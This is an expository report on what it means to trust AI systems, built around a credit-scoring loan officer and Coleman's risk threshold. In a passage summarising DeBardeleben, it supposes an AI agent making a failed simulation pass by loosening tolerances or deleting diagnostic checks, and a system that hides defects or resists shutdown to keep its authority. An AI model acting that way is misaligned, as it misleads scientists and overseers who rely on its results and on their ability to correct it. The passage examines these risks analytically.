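# Trust in AI systems: why it requires risk, and what can justify it

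## What it means to trust an AI system

To trust an AI system is, roughly, to depend on it when it could fail and its failure would cause harm. Researchers in philosophy, psychology, engineering and computer science disagree about whether trust can exist without risk, what people trust a system to do, and whether trust should be based on how a system reasons or on how well it has performed.

The worry that people trust machines too much or too little is older than modern AI. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated equipment, begins with examples of both. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 did not take the controls even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a malfunctioning navigation system alone for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Some paper mill operators,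 by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Engineers call it misuse when people rely on automation where they should not, and disuse when they reject automation that would help them.

### A loan officer and a credit score

Suppose an AI system gives a bank's loan officer a credit score for every applicant, an estimate of how likely that person is to repay. A repaid loan earns the bank 1,000 and a default costs it 10,000, so one default cancels the profit from ten repaid loans. The officer did not build the system and cannot recompute its scores, and her manager will ask her about the defaults.

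A loan officer who *trusts* an AI system believes that it will distinguish applicants who will repay from those who won't, as she expects it to, and accepts that she will be harmed if it doesn't. If she *relies* on it, she approves loans because of its score or lets it approve them by itself, whatever she thinks of it. The system is *trustworthy* if it can distinguish applicants as she expects. This is a property of the system and doesn't depend on her opinion of it.

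Trust in a system, reliance on it, and the system's quality can easily vary independently. A loan officer whose bank requires her to follow the system's score relies on it, perhaps without trusting it at all. Another officer trusts the score but must send every large loan to a committee, so she doesn't rely on it for those loans. The system may be good or bad in either case.

The split between trust and reliance also appears outside invented banks. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students thought aloud and gave interviews about answers from AI systems and human experts. They had a low opinion of the AI ("It's terrible at math") but used it heavily because it was available at two in the morning and nobody would see their mistakes. They trusted human experts more but turned to them less. Competence shaped the students' trust, while convenience and privacy shaped what they did.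 Interviews of this kind can show that the split happens and why, but not how common it is.

Work on AI-assisted decisions now mostly distinguishes trust from reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as the user's subjective attitude and reliance as something shown each time a person accepts or rejects a piece of advice. It adds that more trust does not necessarily lead to more reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction and cites earlier findings that people sometimes take a system's advice despite having reservations about it. So a log of the officer's approvals would measure her reliance and a questionnaire would measure her attitude, but the bank could not use either to determine whether the scores are any good.

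"Trustworthiness" has the least settled meaning of the three words. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that some researchers use it for an objective attribute of the trusted party and others for how that party appears to the person trusting it. A polished interface could raise perceived trustworthiness without preventing a single default. From here on, this report uses the word only for the objective attribute. Mehrotra and colleagues also caution that the concept is contested and that those with the power to define it shape what counts as trustworthy, which applies to the objective sense too.

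### From colleagues to machines

The standard definition of trust comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness must rest on an expectation that the other party will do a particular thing that matters to the trustor, and it must hold whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable, on this account, means having something important to lose. Trust is the willingness to take a risk, which is distinct from actually taking it.

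Mayer and colleagues mainly wanted to distinguish trust from related concepts such as cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes people for bringing him bad news, his employees can predict his reaction, so they don't bring him any.

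They also limited the definition to parties whom the trustor perceives "to act and react with volition". A strict reading excludes a credit score, but the condition depends on the trustor's perception, and people see volition in all sorts of things.

Lee and See extended the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a piece of automation, "will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They deliberately replaced "willingness" with "attitude", following a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The loan officer learns that the score has usually been right (a belief), becomes confident in it (an attitude), plans to follow it (an intention) and signs the approval (behaviour). Trust is the attitude and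 reliance is the behaviour. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on or find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth. If trust were defined as the behaviour, that operator would count as not trusting the machine.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives the most explicit definition of trust in AI. A person trusts an AI model to uphold a "contract" if they perceive the model as trustworthy in that respect and accept vulnerability to its actions. A contract is any behaviour, stated or unstated, that the person expects the model to maintain. The idea comes from the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust as trust in a commitment.

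The word "perceives" in the definition makes trust depend on what the user believes about the model. That belief can be wrong, so people can trust a very poor model or ignore an excellent one.

A model M is "trustworthy to C" if it is *capable* of maintaining the contract C. Sociologists usually judge by the result instead, and consider a trustee trustworthy if the trust was not betrayed. That standard is awkward when, for example, a friend meant to keep a promise and was capable of keeping it, but then caught a cold. Jacovi and colleagues think they can avoid this problem because an AI system has no real intent and its capabilities are well defined. The claim about capabilities is plausible for a credit model, which does one thing, but harder to accept for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users keep discovering what it can and cannot do.

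A user "accepts vulnerability" only if she sees an outcome as both undesirable and possible. The officer must want to avoid defaults and understand that a score could be wrong but isn't certain to be. If she sees no risk, she doesn't trust the system by this definition, even if she is happy to use it.

The definition also includes a purpose: people trust in order to anticipate that M will maintain C under uncertainty. They don't have to anticipate correctly to count as trusting, so an officer can go on trusting a system that keeps surprising her. To address whether she should, Jacovi and colleagues use the separate notion of warranted trust, which is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness.

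Because the definition ties trust to a person and a contract, people can trust the same system to do different things. The officer trusts the score to keep defaulters out. An applicant who has a say in whether the bank uses the score trusts it not to deny him a loan he deserves or overcharge him for it. A model could do what the officer trusts it to do and still fail the applicant.

### Distrust is a belief too

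Jacovi and colleagues, adapting a definition by the philosopher Jonathan Tallant, treat distrust as a belief with its own content rather than the mere absence of trust: H perceives that M is *not* trustworthy to C, and therefore does not accept vulnerability to M's actions. On her first morning, the loan officer has no view of the system, so she neither trusts nor distrusts it. A year later, after several self-employed customers with high scores have defaulted, she believes that the score fails for the self-employed. This distrust leads her to manage the risk by asking them for three years of accounts.

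She can hardly trust and distrust a system on the same matter at the same time, though she can do neither. She can also trust the score for salaried applicants while distrusting it for everyone else.

The older literature uses "distrust" differently. Lee and See define it as trust that falls short of what the system can do, so it is always a mistake. For Jacovi and colleagues, distrust can be correct, and also useful, since it lets people benefit from a flawed system by avoiding its flaws. Their account seems better. It also shows a problem with any survey that asks people whether they trust AI, because a "no" may come from someone who thinks badly of AI or from someone who has never thought about it.

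### Can anyone trust a machine, or only rely on it?

None of the definitions so far answers a philosophical objection. You depend on your chair to hold you and on the weather not to turn suddenly cold, and either could let you down. Yet the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports that many philosophers think you merely rely on the chair and the weather, rather than trust them.

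The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she imagined a local shop where someone had poisoned some of the food. People may have to keep shopping there, and they may count on the new security guards to scare off the poisoner. They still rely on others but no longer trust them. In Baier's view, they have stopped relying on other people's *good will*, as opposed to their habits, fear or greed. Her other example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours set their day by his regular habits. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Baier first defines trusting people as leaving oneself open to harm from them, knowing that they could turn out to be hostile or indifferent but not expecting it.

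Baier added that trust is a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and usually leaves B some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has been untrustworthy even if she meant well, because nobody entrusted her with that decision. One can describe a credit-scoring system that starts to set interest rates in the same way, without making any claim about its will.

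Later philosophers took from Baier the test that you trust someone only if you could feel betrayed by them. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that this misreads her. Baier wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", but later discussion left out "let down". A goalkeeper who trusts a defender to cover the near post feels let down when the defender fails, but it would be silly to call this betrayal. The same goes for a stranger who tells you the wrong time. The paper treats trust as reliance within a joint enterprise, and says betrayal is possible only in enterprises that depend on loyalty. If that is right, the fact that software cannot be disloyal does not settle whether we can trust it. Someone would still have to show that a program can take part in a joint enterprise in which it is supposed to do a share of the work.

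Two papers from 2020 made the case against trust in AI. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (Hatherley 2020) compares a burglar with a patient to distinguish trusting someone from only depending on them. The burglar has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month and relies on her to do it again, but doesn't trust her. The patient, who has a chronic illness, trusts the doctor who has supported him for fifteen years and is confident that she will help with his pain.

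Hatherley argues that an AI system lacks the motives and obligations involved in a patient's trust in a doctor. On several leading accounts, including Baier's, to trust people is to count on their good will, or on their taking your interests into account because they are yours. An AI system has no motives, so it can offer neither. Trust in a doctor also places a duty on the doctor, who is to blame if she neglects it. If an AI system misdiagnosed a patient and the patient died, people would hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible. Hatherley compares trust in AI to trust in the sunrise and recommends the phrase "reliable AI". He thinks the distinction matters beyond vocabulary because, as systems outperform doctors and doctors defer to them, patients may lose a trusting relationship and get a dependable instrument instead.

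Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches a similar conclusion. He collects five components of trust from the philosophical literature: confidence that the other party will do something, belief in their competence to do it, vulnerability to their actions, the possibility of betrayal, and a suitable motive, either good will or a commitment to the relationship. AI can meet only the first three. A "rational" account of trust, which treats it as a calculated prediction, requires no more than those, but Ryan replies that such an account describes reliance, not trust, because it ignores why the trustee acts. He criticizes the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines extended trustworthiness to the technology itself. He fears that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

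That fear is reasonable. The argument from the checklist is weaker, because it depends almost entirely on the claim that prediction under vulnerability is not "really" trust, which a defender of the rational account will deny. Ryan also considered only narrow AI, systems built for specific tasks. His argument may well extend to the general-purpose systems of 2026, but someone has to show that it does.

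The defenders of trust in AI disagree with one another. Jacovi and colleagues accept Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. They say that a person relies on a stool and does not feel betrayed when it breaks, because she never attributed intent to it. People do attribute intent to AI systems, they argue, so "reliance" is the wrong word for their attitude. This is plausible as psychology, and Lancaster University's *Configuring Ethical AI in Healthcare* answers Hatherley similarly, citing sociological studies in which people's relations with technology are social, affective, playful and frustrating as well as functional. But this shows only that people have the attitude, and Ryan would agree that they do but call it misplaced. Jacovi and colleagues also define AI as automation to which the user attributes intent. Oddly, this implies that an officer who regards the credit score as a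 fancy calculator would merely rely on it, while a colleague who attributes intent to the same score would trust it.

Max Shen, in *Trust in AI* (2022), instead treats AI as a tool. Trust in a tool concerns only its behaviour, so AI's lack of motives does not matter. This suits the loan officer, who wants to know whether applicants with high scores repay. It also gives Hatherley most of what he asked for, and his remaining disagreement with Shen is largely about the word "trust".

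The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen disputes the premise that only agents can be trusted. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), he argues that one important form of trust is a settled habit of not questioning. A climber who trusts her rope doesn't wonder, as she climbs, whether it will hold. People can trust ropes, the ground and their phones in this way, and can feel something close to betrayal when these things fail. The account fits much everyday AI use, in which people have stopped checking the answers. But it is hard to reconcile with the definition of Jacovi and colleagues. The officer who no longer thinks about wrong scores is a clear example of trust for Nguyen, but under their definition she may not trust the system at all, because she no longer perceives a risk.

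### Relational accounts

More recent work often shifts the question from the machine to the people around it. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) keeps the moral element and applies it to AI. It defines trusting something as relying on it and also believing that it *ought* to act in a trustworthy manner. Hatherley ruled out trust in machines because of this same "ought". The duty makes better sense if it falls on the people around a credit-scoring model, since the model itself has made no commitment to anyone.

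Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, argue that trust in AI is trust in relationships that AI mediates, between users on one side and developers, deployers and lawmakers on the other. They object to the assumption, which they find in the EU's framework and in many auditing tools, that engineers can build trust into a system and certify it. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which relationships make someone a person, and conclude that trust grows out of long collaboration with the communities that a system affects. On this view, designers who encourage users to over-rely on a product violate norms of honesty and respect. People who have been surveilled or discriminated against may distrust a system that passes every audit, and Amugongo and colleagues regard that distrust as legitimate, not as a fault to correct.

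Jacovi and colleagues had already excluded this kind of trust from their definition, describing trust in a model because of its developer as trust between people by proxy. The disagreement is partly about which part of the situation should be called trust. The relational account is clearly better at handling blame because it places obligations on parties who can bear them, and it addresses Ryan's worry about responsibility better than a ban on the word "trust" would. It is less helpful for the officer's daily work, because even if she has excellent relations with the vendor, she still needs to know whether this system can identify which of her applicants will repay.

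### The thin sense of trust

In the rest of this report, "trust" has the thin sense introduced in the loan example, which is believing that the system will do what one expects and accepting the harm if it does not. The system needs no good will, duty or intent. This sense is close to the definitions of Lee and See and of Jacovi and colleagues, and it does not make trust depend on whether the user sees a mind in the software. Readers who agree with Hatherley can substitute "confident reliance" for "trust" throughout without changing any experimental result.

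The choice leaves open whether a machine could ever have the kind of motive Baier had in mind, and whether a user who feels betrayed by a machine is making a mistake. It also leaves open who should answer for the 10,000 when a high scorer defaults, and how much the trusting person must be aware of. An officer who stopped thinking about defaults years ago may or may not still count as having accepted them, depending on how risk is related to trust.

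## Why trust is said to require risk

Whether an officer who has stopped thinking about defaults still trusts the credit score depends partly on what trust is for. If people trust in order to anticipate behaviour under uncertainty, as Jacovi and colleagues hold, then a person who cannot come to harm has no use for trust. The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. People trust in order to anticipate behaviour that is uncertain and could harm them.
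2. If no harm is possible, or the outcome is already certain, there is nothing of this kind to anticipate.
3. So trust has no work to do where there is no risk.
4. So there is no trust where there is no risk.

The step from 3 to 4 is the doubtful one. Something can exist where it isn't needed, like a smoke alarm in a room where nothing can burn. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker, who reviewed theories of trust in people and in automation, claim only that people *need* trust when a risk exists or they perceive one. Jacovi and colleagues make the stronger claim that trust can't exist without a perceived risk, because they define trust as accepting a vulnerability, and nobody can accept a vulnerability she doesn't see. Most of the objections below apply only to the stronger claim.

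### Four cases without trust

Jacovi and colleagues use "risk" to mean an event that would be bad for the trusting person, results from dealing with the trusted party, and may or may not happen. Their two conditions are that the user sees the event as undesirable and as possible. It helps to consider cases that don't meet both conditions.

Suppose the vendor of the credit score gives the loan officer a practice version with invented applicants. She knows the scores can be wrong, but a wrong score harms nobody. Although she may well form an opinion of the system while using it, by the definition she doesn't yet trust it, because she has no risk to accept.

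A user may also believe that a harmful error is impossible. For example, the software may copy each applicant's account number from the bank's own records, and the officer may believe that it cannot get this wrong. She then sees no risk, so she doesn't count as trusting the software to copy correctly. If the copying can in fact fail, she could suffer a loss that she never accepted. She also doesn't trust the system where she is certain it will fail. If she knows that it gives every applicant under 21 the same meaningless score, she ignores those scores and takes no chance on them.

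In other cases the user already knows the answer. The officer has followed an applicant's business for ten years and decides to approve his loan before the score arrives. A wrong score can't cause harm, because she isn't depending on it. Jacovi and colleagues think that much research on explaining AI systems has this flaw, since it asks people whether they trust a model on tasks they could easily do themselves. Their example is ERASER, a collection of seven datasets for testing whether language models can justify their answers. They sorted the datasets by text length, as a rough measure of how much a person would depend on help, and by whether a wrong answer could harm anyone. The average text ranged from 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 4,761. Only two or three datasets combined long texts with possible harm, including one in which the model reads an article about a clinical trial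 and infers whether the treatment had an effect. Jacovi and colleagues concede that even an easy task can require trust if the stakes are high.

The last case is an expert who inspects the credit model for the bank. She can find out whether it can do what the officer expects, but none of her money or loans depend on it. Jacovi and colleagues compare such an expert to a teacher who marks students' work. Her report may lead the officer to trust the model, although she never does so herself. One reason to distinguish trustworthiness from trust is therefore that an expert can establish it without taking any risk. If she stakes her reputation on the report, she becomes vulnerable too, but to the risk of having misjudged the model.

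### Coleman's condition

These cases show where trust is absent, but not how good a system must be before it makes sense to trust it. The sociologist James Coleman, who compared placing trust to placing a bet, offered a rule for this in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a paper from the early 1980s. His book *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) made the rule well known.

One of his examples is a phone call to Hambros, a London merchant bank, on a Friday afternoon. A Norwegian shipowner needed £200,000 at once, because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his repaired ship without a cash payment. The manager at Hambros arranged the payment within minutes, without a signed contract. He knew that the bank could lose £200,000 and had a rougher idea of what it might gain in future business, but he could not know whether the shipowner would repay.

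Let *p* be the chance that the trusted party does what is expected, *G* the gain if it does and *L* the loss if it doesn't. The person who trusts gains *G* with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected value of trusting is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Someone who neither seeks nor avoids risk should trust if this is greater than zero. Moving the loss to the other side gives *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, and dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*G* gives Coleman's condition:

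*p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*G*.

The left side is the odds that the trusted party performs, and the right side is the loss relative to the gain. Solving for *p* gives *p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

For the loan officer, *p* is the chance that an applicant with a high score will repay. A default costs 10,000 and a repaid loan earns 1,000, so the odds of repayment must be better than 10 to 1. This puts the threshold at 10/11, or about 0.91. If nine of every hundred high scorers default, the bank earns 91,000 and loses 90,000, which leaves it 1,000 ahead. If ten default, it loses 10,000 overall, so the officer should not follow a system whose high scores are right only nine times out of ten.

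With the gain fixed at 1,000, the threshold depends on the loss:

| Loss from a default | Chance of repayment above which lending pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 |

If a default costs nothing, the threshold falls to zero. The officer should then follow the score as long as it has any chance of being right, even if the system is terrible. Her manager couldn't infer what she thinks of the system from her willingness to follow it. This gives a fairly exact meaning to the claim that trust is unnecessary without risk, because her belief about the system no longer affects what she should do. She may still have such a belief, however. Coleman's condition therefore supports the weaker claim, that people need trust only where there is risk, but the stronger claim, that trust can't exist without risk, depends on how trust is defined.

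The rule also assumes that the officer earns nothing if she doesn't trust the system. If she could instead make an average of 200 per applicant using her own judgement, trusting the score would have to earn more than 200, which raises the threshold to 10,200/11,000, or about 0.93. An officer who dislikes losses more than she likes gains would set the threshold higher still.

Coleman thought that *p* is often the least well known of the three quantities, and that people look for information to move their estimate of it well above or below the point where the decision could go either way. A loan officer who puts the chance of repayment at 0.92 has good reason to look harder at the record, because a small error in that estimate would turn a profit into a loss. An officer who puts it at 0.99 or 0.5 has less reason to look further.

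The loan officer also has to act on her beliefs about the gains and losses, and other people can change those beliefs. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing, in which people sell products and recruit further sellers, told stories that made the cost of recruiting friends and family seem like a benefit. Joining then looked rational to the recruits by Coleman's rule. Similarly, if a vendor persuaded the loan officer that a default costs 1,000 when it really costs 10,000, her threshold would drop from 0.91 to 0.50 without any improvement in the system.

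### Risk, danger and confidence

Coleman's rule covers small losses as well as large ones, but the sociologist Niklas Luhmann wanted to reserve the word "trust" for a narrower set of situations. *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000) argues that trust is possible only if the potential damage may be greater than the advantage sought. Otherwise a person would just calculate that the risk was acceptable and go ahead. The psychologist Morton Deutsch had proposed a similar requirement in 1962. In his definition, which Kretschmer quotes, the penalty for misplaced trust exceeds the gain.

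In Coleman's terms, they require *L* to be greater than *G*, which puts the threshold above one half. The bank's loans easily meet this requirement, but the requirement gives odd results near the border. A loan would require no trust if a default cost 900 but would require trust if it cost 1,100, and nothing important seems to change for the officer between the two. Luhmann has a better reason for his view, which is that trust is required only if a bad outcome would make you regret what you did.

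Luhmann distinguishes risk from danger because people can regret only what they could have avoided. Risk comes from one's own decisions, while danger exists whatever one decides. Most of us leave the house every morning without a weapon and don't consider doing otherwise, an attitude Luhmann calls "confidence". Parents who leave their child alone with a babysitter have to trust her, because they could have stayed at home. People blame the circumstances when their confidence is disappointed, but if something goes wrong with the babysitter, the parents also have to consider that they chose badly.

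In Luhmann's sense of the terms, confidence can turn into trust when people see that they could avoid the relationship. If the bank makes its officer follow the credit score, she can have at most confidence in the score. If the bank lets her overrule it, she can come to trust it, because following it is then a choice she could regret.

### Attitude, intention and act

For Luhmann, a person who does nothing runs no risk. Mayer and colleagues agree that the risk lies in the act, not in the willingness they call trust. In their example, a supervisor may trust an employee with an important account, but he faces the consequences of a mistake only if he lets her handle it. Likewise, the loan officer can trust the score without exposing the bank to any risk. The bank can lose 10,000 only once she signs an approval.

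Trust requires a risk that a person has in view, although she need not be taking it at that moment. The officer risks nothing when she trusts the score on Sunday, but she is willing to lend on Monday, when a loan could go wrong. If no loan could ever go wrong, she would have no risk to accept, so her case is consistent with the claim that trust requires risk.

Mayer and colleagues propose that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive in a situation, and take the risk if their trust is greater. A loan officer may therefore trust a system's score enough for a loan of 5,000 but not for one of 500,000, without changing her mind about the system. Mayer and colleagues also point out that people can take risks without trusting anyone. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain, but he is not making himself vulnerable to another party.

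Later researchers tried to combine this account with that of Lee and See, who define trust as an attitude. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) proposes a model in which people weigh trust as an attitude against perceived risk, and the result is trust as an intention. For example, you may say that you trust your car's navigation system but still take your usual route in rush hour, because you have the attitude without the intention. Wisniewski and colleagues add that trust is irrelevant when the system is certain to help, since there is then nothing to lose.

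In the model, Wisniewski and colleagues confusingly use "perceived risk" for what a person expects to gain or lose *without* the system's help. If an accident blocks the motorway, the driver has a lot to lose by staying on it, which is a reason to follow the navigation system. In the account of Mayer and colleagues, by contrast, greater perceived risk makes people less likely to act on their trust. A loan officer who rates her situation "very" risky on a questionnaire may be afraid of following an inaccurate score, which would make her less likely to rely on the system, or of lending without a score, which would make her more likely to rely on it.

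More usefully, the model separates actual from perceived quantities. A driver may judge her navigation system accurately but underrate her own knowledge of the roads, and so follow its directions when she would do better without them. In the same way, a loan officer who underrates her own judgement can rely too much on a score she understands accurately. More information about the system would not help her much. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker draw another distinction, between the risk people perceive in a situation and the risk they perceive in a relationship. They report that the second is the one with a strong negative relationship to trust.

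### People who see no risk

The most trusting users, those with Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, often see no risk, so they seem to fall outside Jacovi and colleagues' definition of trust.

Some sociologists object to the link between trust and risk on similar grounds. In *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, Frederiksen concludes from interviews about trust between people that trust and risk are different ways of perceiving the social world and managing uncertainty, rather than two parts of the same decision. Frederiksen and Heinskou (2015) call the theoretical link between the two fallacious. In their view, people who trust anticipate how a process will unfold rather than calculate the chances of specific events.

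This is a good objection to Coleman's rule as a description of how people think. Hardly anyone decides whether to trust a friend by comparing the odds with a ratio of losses to gains, and the rule makes more sense as a standard for decisions like the bank's. It is a weaker objection to the claim that trust requires risk. Frederiksen himself describes how people work to contain risk so that they can maintain their trust, which he calls "risk compartmentalisation", and people who do this have presumably noticed the risk. The point about processes also fits a long friendship better than a credit score, because the officer's losses come from specific events.

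A defender of the definition can reply that someone can believe in a risk without thinking about it. Suppose the officer who hasn't thought about defaults for years is asked whether the score could be wrong. If she says that it could, and that she would have to answer for the loss, she still accepts the risk of harm, so she trusts the score. If she sincerely says that it cannot be wrong, she accepts no risk, so by the definition she doesn't trust it.

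The reply works well for the forgetful officer but poorly for the one who thinks the score is infallible. She is the officer most likely to cause a loss by following a bad score, and it sounds strange to say that she doesn't trust it. One could loosen the condition so that either real or perceived risk is enough for trust, or keep the definition and say that she relies on the score because of a false belief about it. The choice matters less than it seems, as long as the bank looks at what she does as well as what she says. If the bank asked only whether she trusts the score, in the strict sense, it would miss her overreliance on it, which is its worst problem.

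### Trivial matters and unchosen exposure

People also say that they trust their friends in unimportant matters, such as choosing a film. Mayer and colleagues would reply that you can cooperate with someone without trusting them if the matter isn't important to you. That is true, but in most such cases something small is still at stake, such as an evening wasted on a bad film.

*The Trust-Vulnerability Relation* (Hannibal, 2022), a dissertation on trust in robots, offers some evidence that people feel vulnerable in mundane situations. Hannibal argues from conceptual analysis that vulnerability is a precondition of trust, and then looks for it in an online study of people shopping for clothes with a robot's help. In each of three scenarios, the robot subtly breached trust over money, privacy or transparency. People felt vulnerable, and this correlated with their trust ratings. The correlation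 cannot show that trust *requires* vulnerability, but the findings do make shopping for clothes a poor example of trust without risk.

A convincing example of trust with nothing at stake is harder to find. If a friend picks one of two identical mugs for you and you say "I trust you", you are probably joking, though you may also be expressing a general trust in your friend that you formed when more was at stake.

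The claim that trust requires risk does not imply that every risk involves trust, so people who never chose to take a risk are not counterexamples to it. A loan applicant may depend on a credit score more than the loan officer does, but many banks don't ask whether he wants one. A company whose servers are attacked by someone else's AI agent never decided to trust that agent.

Applicants who have no choice about whether an AI system scores them make it harder to claim that trust involves *accepting* vulnerability. Jacovi and colleagues describe applicants as taking a risk on the score "if they have a choice" about its use, and Luhmann would say that an applicant without a choice faces a danger rather than a risk. Such an applicant may still believe that the system will treat him fairly, but it seems wrong to infer that he accepts his vulnerability to harm, since he may only be resigned to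 it. The inference is more reasonable if he could take his application to a bank with human underwriters and stays. So a bank's report that thousands of customers use its AI system is not evidence that they trust it unless they could have gone elsewhere.

### Checking instead of trusting

Another way to avoid vulnerability is to check everything. *Trust and the Changing Terms of Social Solidarity* (Seligman, 2001) starts from a saying attributed to Lenin, that trust is good but control is better. Seligman argues that you have control or confidence when you know what to expect, and you need trust to keep dealing with people when you don't. Mayer and colleagues expected trust to replace supervision in self-directed teams, because managers cannot directly observe everyone's work.

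If full checking removes the need for trust, the usual reason to trust an AI system anyway is that checking costs money. Suppose that a second analyst can review an application for 300, and that she always spots the applicants who would default. If 95 per cent of high scorers repay, the bank earns an average of 450 per high scorer by trusting the score. If it has every application reviewed, it earns an average of 950 from the loans it makes and pays 300 for the review, which leaves 650, so checking is better. If 98 per cent repay, the bank earns 780 by trusting the score and 680 by checking, so the review is no longer worth paying for.

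Checking costs 300 per application, while trusting the score costs the bank an average of 10,000 multiplied by the chance of default. These costs are equal when the chance of default is 3 per cent, so the officer should trust the score without a review only if the chance of repayment is above 0.97. Coleman's threshold, above which trusting the score is better than making no loans, is lower, at 0.91. Cheap and reliable checks therefore raise the standard that a system must meet before it makes sense to trust it unchecked.

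Few real checks are as good as this analyst's. She may miss things, and then the bank has to trust her or the records she uses. If she reviews one application in ten, the officer still depends on the score for the other nine. Checking usually reduces the risk and moves some of it elsewhere, and trust concerns the remaining risk. An officer who accepts a score she could have checked can still be trusting it, because trust as Mayer and colleagues define it doesn't depend on whether she can check.

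### Must the trusted party have something to lose?

When one person trusts another, the trusted person usually has something to lose too. The shipowner who phoned Hambros would have found it hard to borrow again if he had kept the money. The handbook chapter *Risk and Trust* traces a version of this idea to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who saw trust as rational confidence in other people's cooperation, safeguarded by an authority powerful enough to enforce promises.

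DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that trust in people has a safeguard that trust in AI systems lacks. People know before they act that they may lose their jobs or professional standing if they misuse their authority. Engineers can retrain an AI system, restrict it or switch it off, but it has no career to protect, and the consequences of its mistakes fall on the people and institutions around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

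DeBardeleben's main example is an AI agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. The agent could make the program finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing a diagnostic check, and either change might hide that the physics had gone wrong. A scientist could take the same shortcut, but she would know that it might later hurt her. The agent may be able to predict the damage just as well, but DeBardeleben argues that predicting a consequence is different from having to bear it.

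One response is that we don't require an autopilot to have anything at stake. We hold its manufacturer and operators responsible, and could do the same for AI. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but he thinks that liability must lead to controls before the system acts, because otherwise it mostly helps to assign blame afterwards. Another response is to build systems that do care about their own future. He accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts that it would be safer, because a system that wanted to keep its authority might hide its defects or resist being shut down.

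Hannibal also asked whether trust between humans and robots has to be mutual, and interviewed experts about how robots might be vulnerable. One concern was that robots need to identify malicious people. But the risk of being damaged by a vandal would give a robot a reason to keep its promises only if the damage mattered to the robot and depended on how it treated the person who trusted it.

Coleman's condition suggests that a stake of this kind is useful but not necessary. The trusted party's possible losses don't appear in the condition, and they matter only because they may affect *p*, the chance that the party will perform. If the bank has the repayment records of 50,000 similar applicants, it can estimate *p* directly, and knowing that the scoring system had something to lose would add little. The supercomputer agent is a harder case because it may face situations that nobody has tested,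 and it lacks the fear of consequences that would give some reassurance about a human in those situations. DeBardeleben himself allows that the difference may be negligible for a system that only reads and summarises.

DeBardeleben's argument is also in tension with that of Mayer and colleagues, who hold that the threat of punishment lets people cooperate without trust. On their view, sanctions partly replace trust between people, so cooperation without sanctions depends more on trust. DeBardeleben wants other safeguards to take the place of sanctions. He proposes that the process that suggests an action should never be its only approver and auditor, and he defines trust as a willingness to delegate once somebody has assessed and limited the remaining risk.

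The vendor can have a stake even if the system cannot. Coleman distinguished advisers, who lose only their credibility when they recommend the wrong person, from guarantors, who lose their own resources. Hambros was a guarantor to the bank in Amsterdam because it owed the £200,000 whether or not the shipowner repaid. Most of what a vendor tells the loan officer about its credit score is advice in this sense. If the vendor agreed to refund 4,000 for every high scorer who defaulted, the bank's loss would fall to 6,000 and the officer's threshold to about 0.86. The vendor would also have its own reason to improve the scores.

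## What the system is trusted to do, and why that is often vague

A loan officer can trust a credit score for years without being able to say exactly what she trusts it to do, and a colleague who trusts the same score may expect something different from it. If the score's vendor agreed to refund part of the loss whenever a high scorer defaulted, its lawyers would have to define a high score, a default and the period the refund covers. Most people who use AI systems have no document that defines what they trust the system to do.

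### From commitments to contracts

The idea that we trust people to do particular things because they have undertaken to do them owes much to Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014). On her account, you trust someone to do something if you believe she has a commitment to do it and you rely on her to meet it. You distrust her if you believe she has the commitment but don't rely on her to meet it. Hawley used "commitment" broadly. Commitments can be explicit or unspoken, weighty or trivial, and a person can acquire one through a job or a situation without wanting it.

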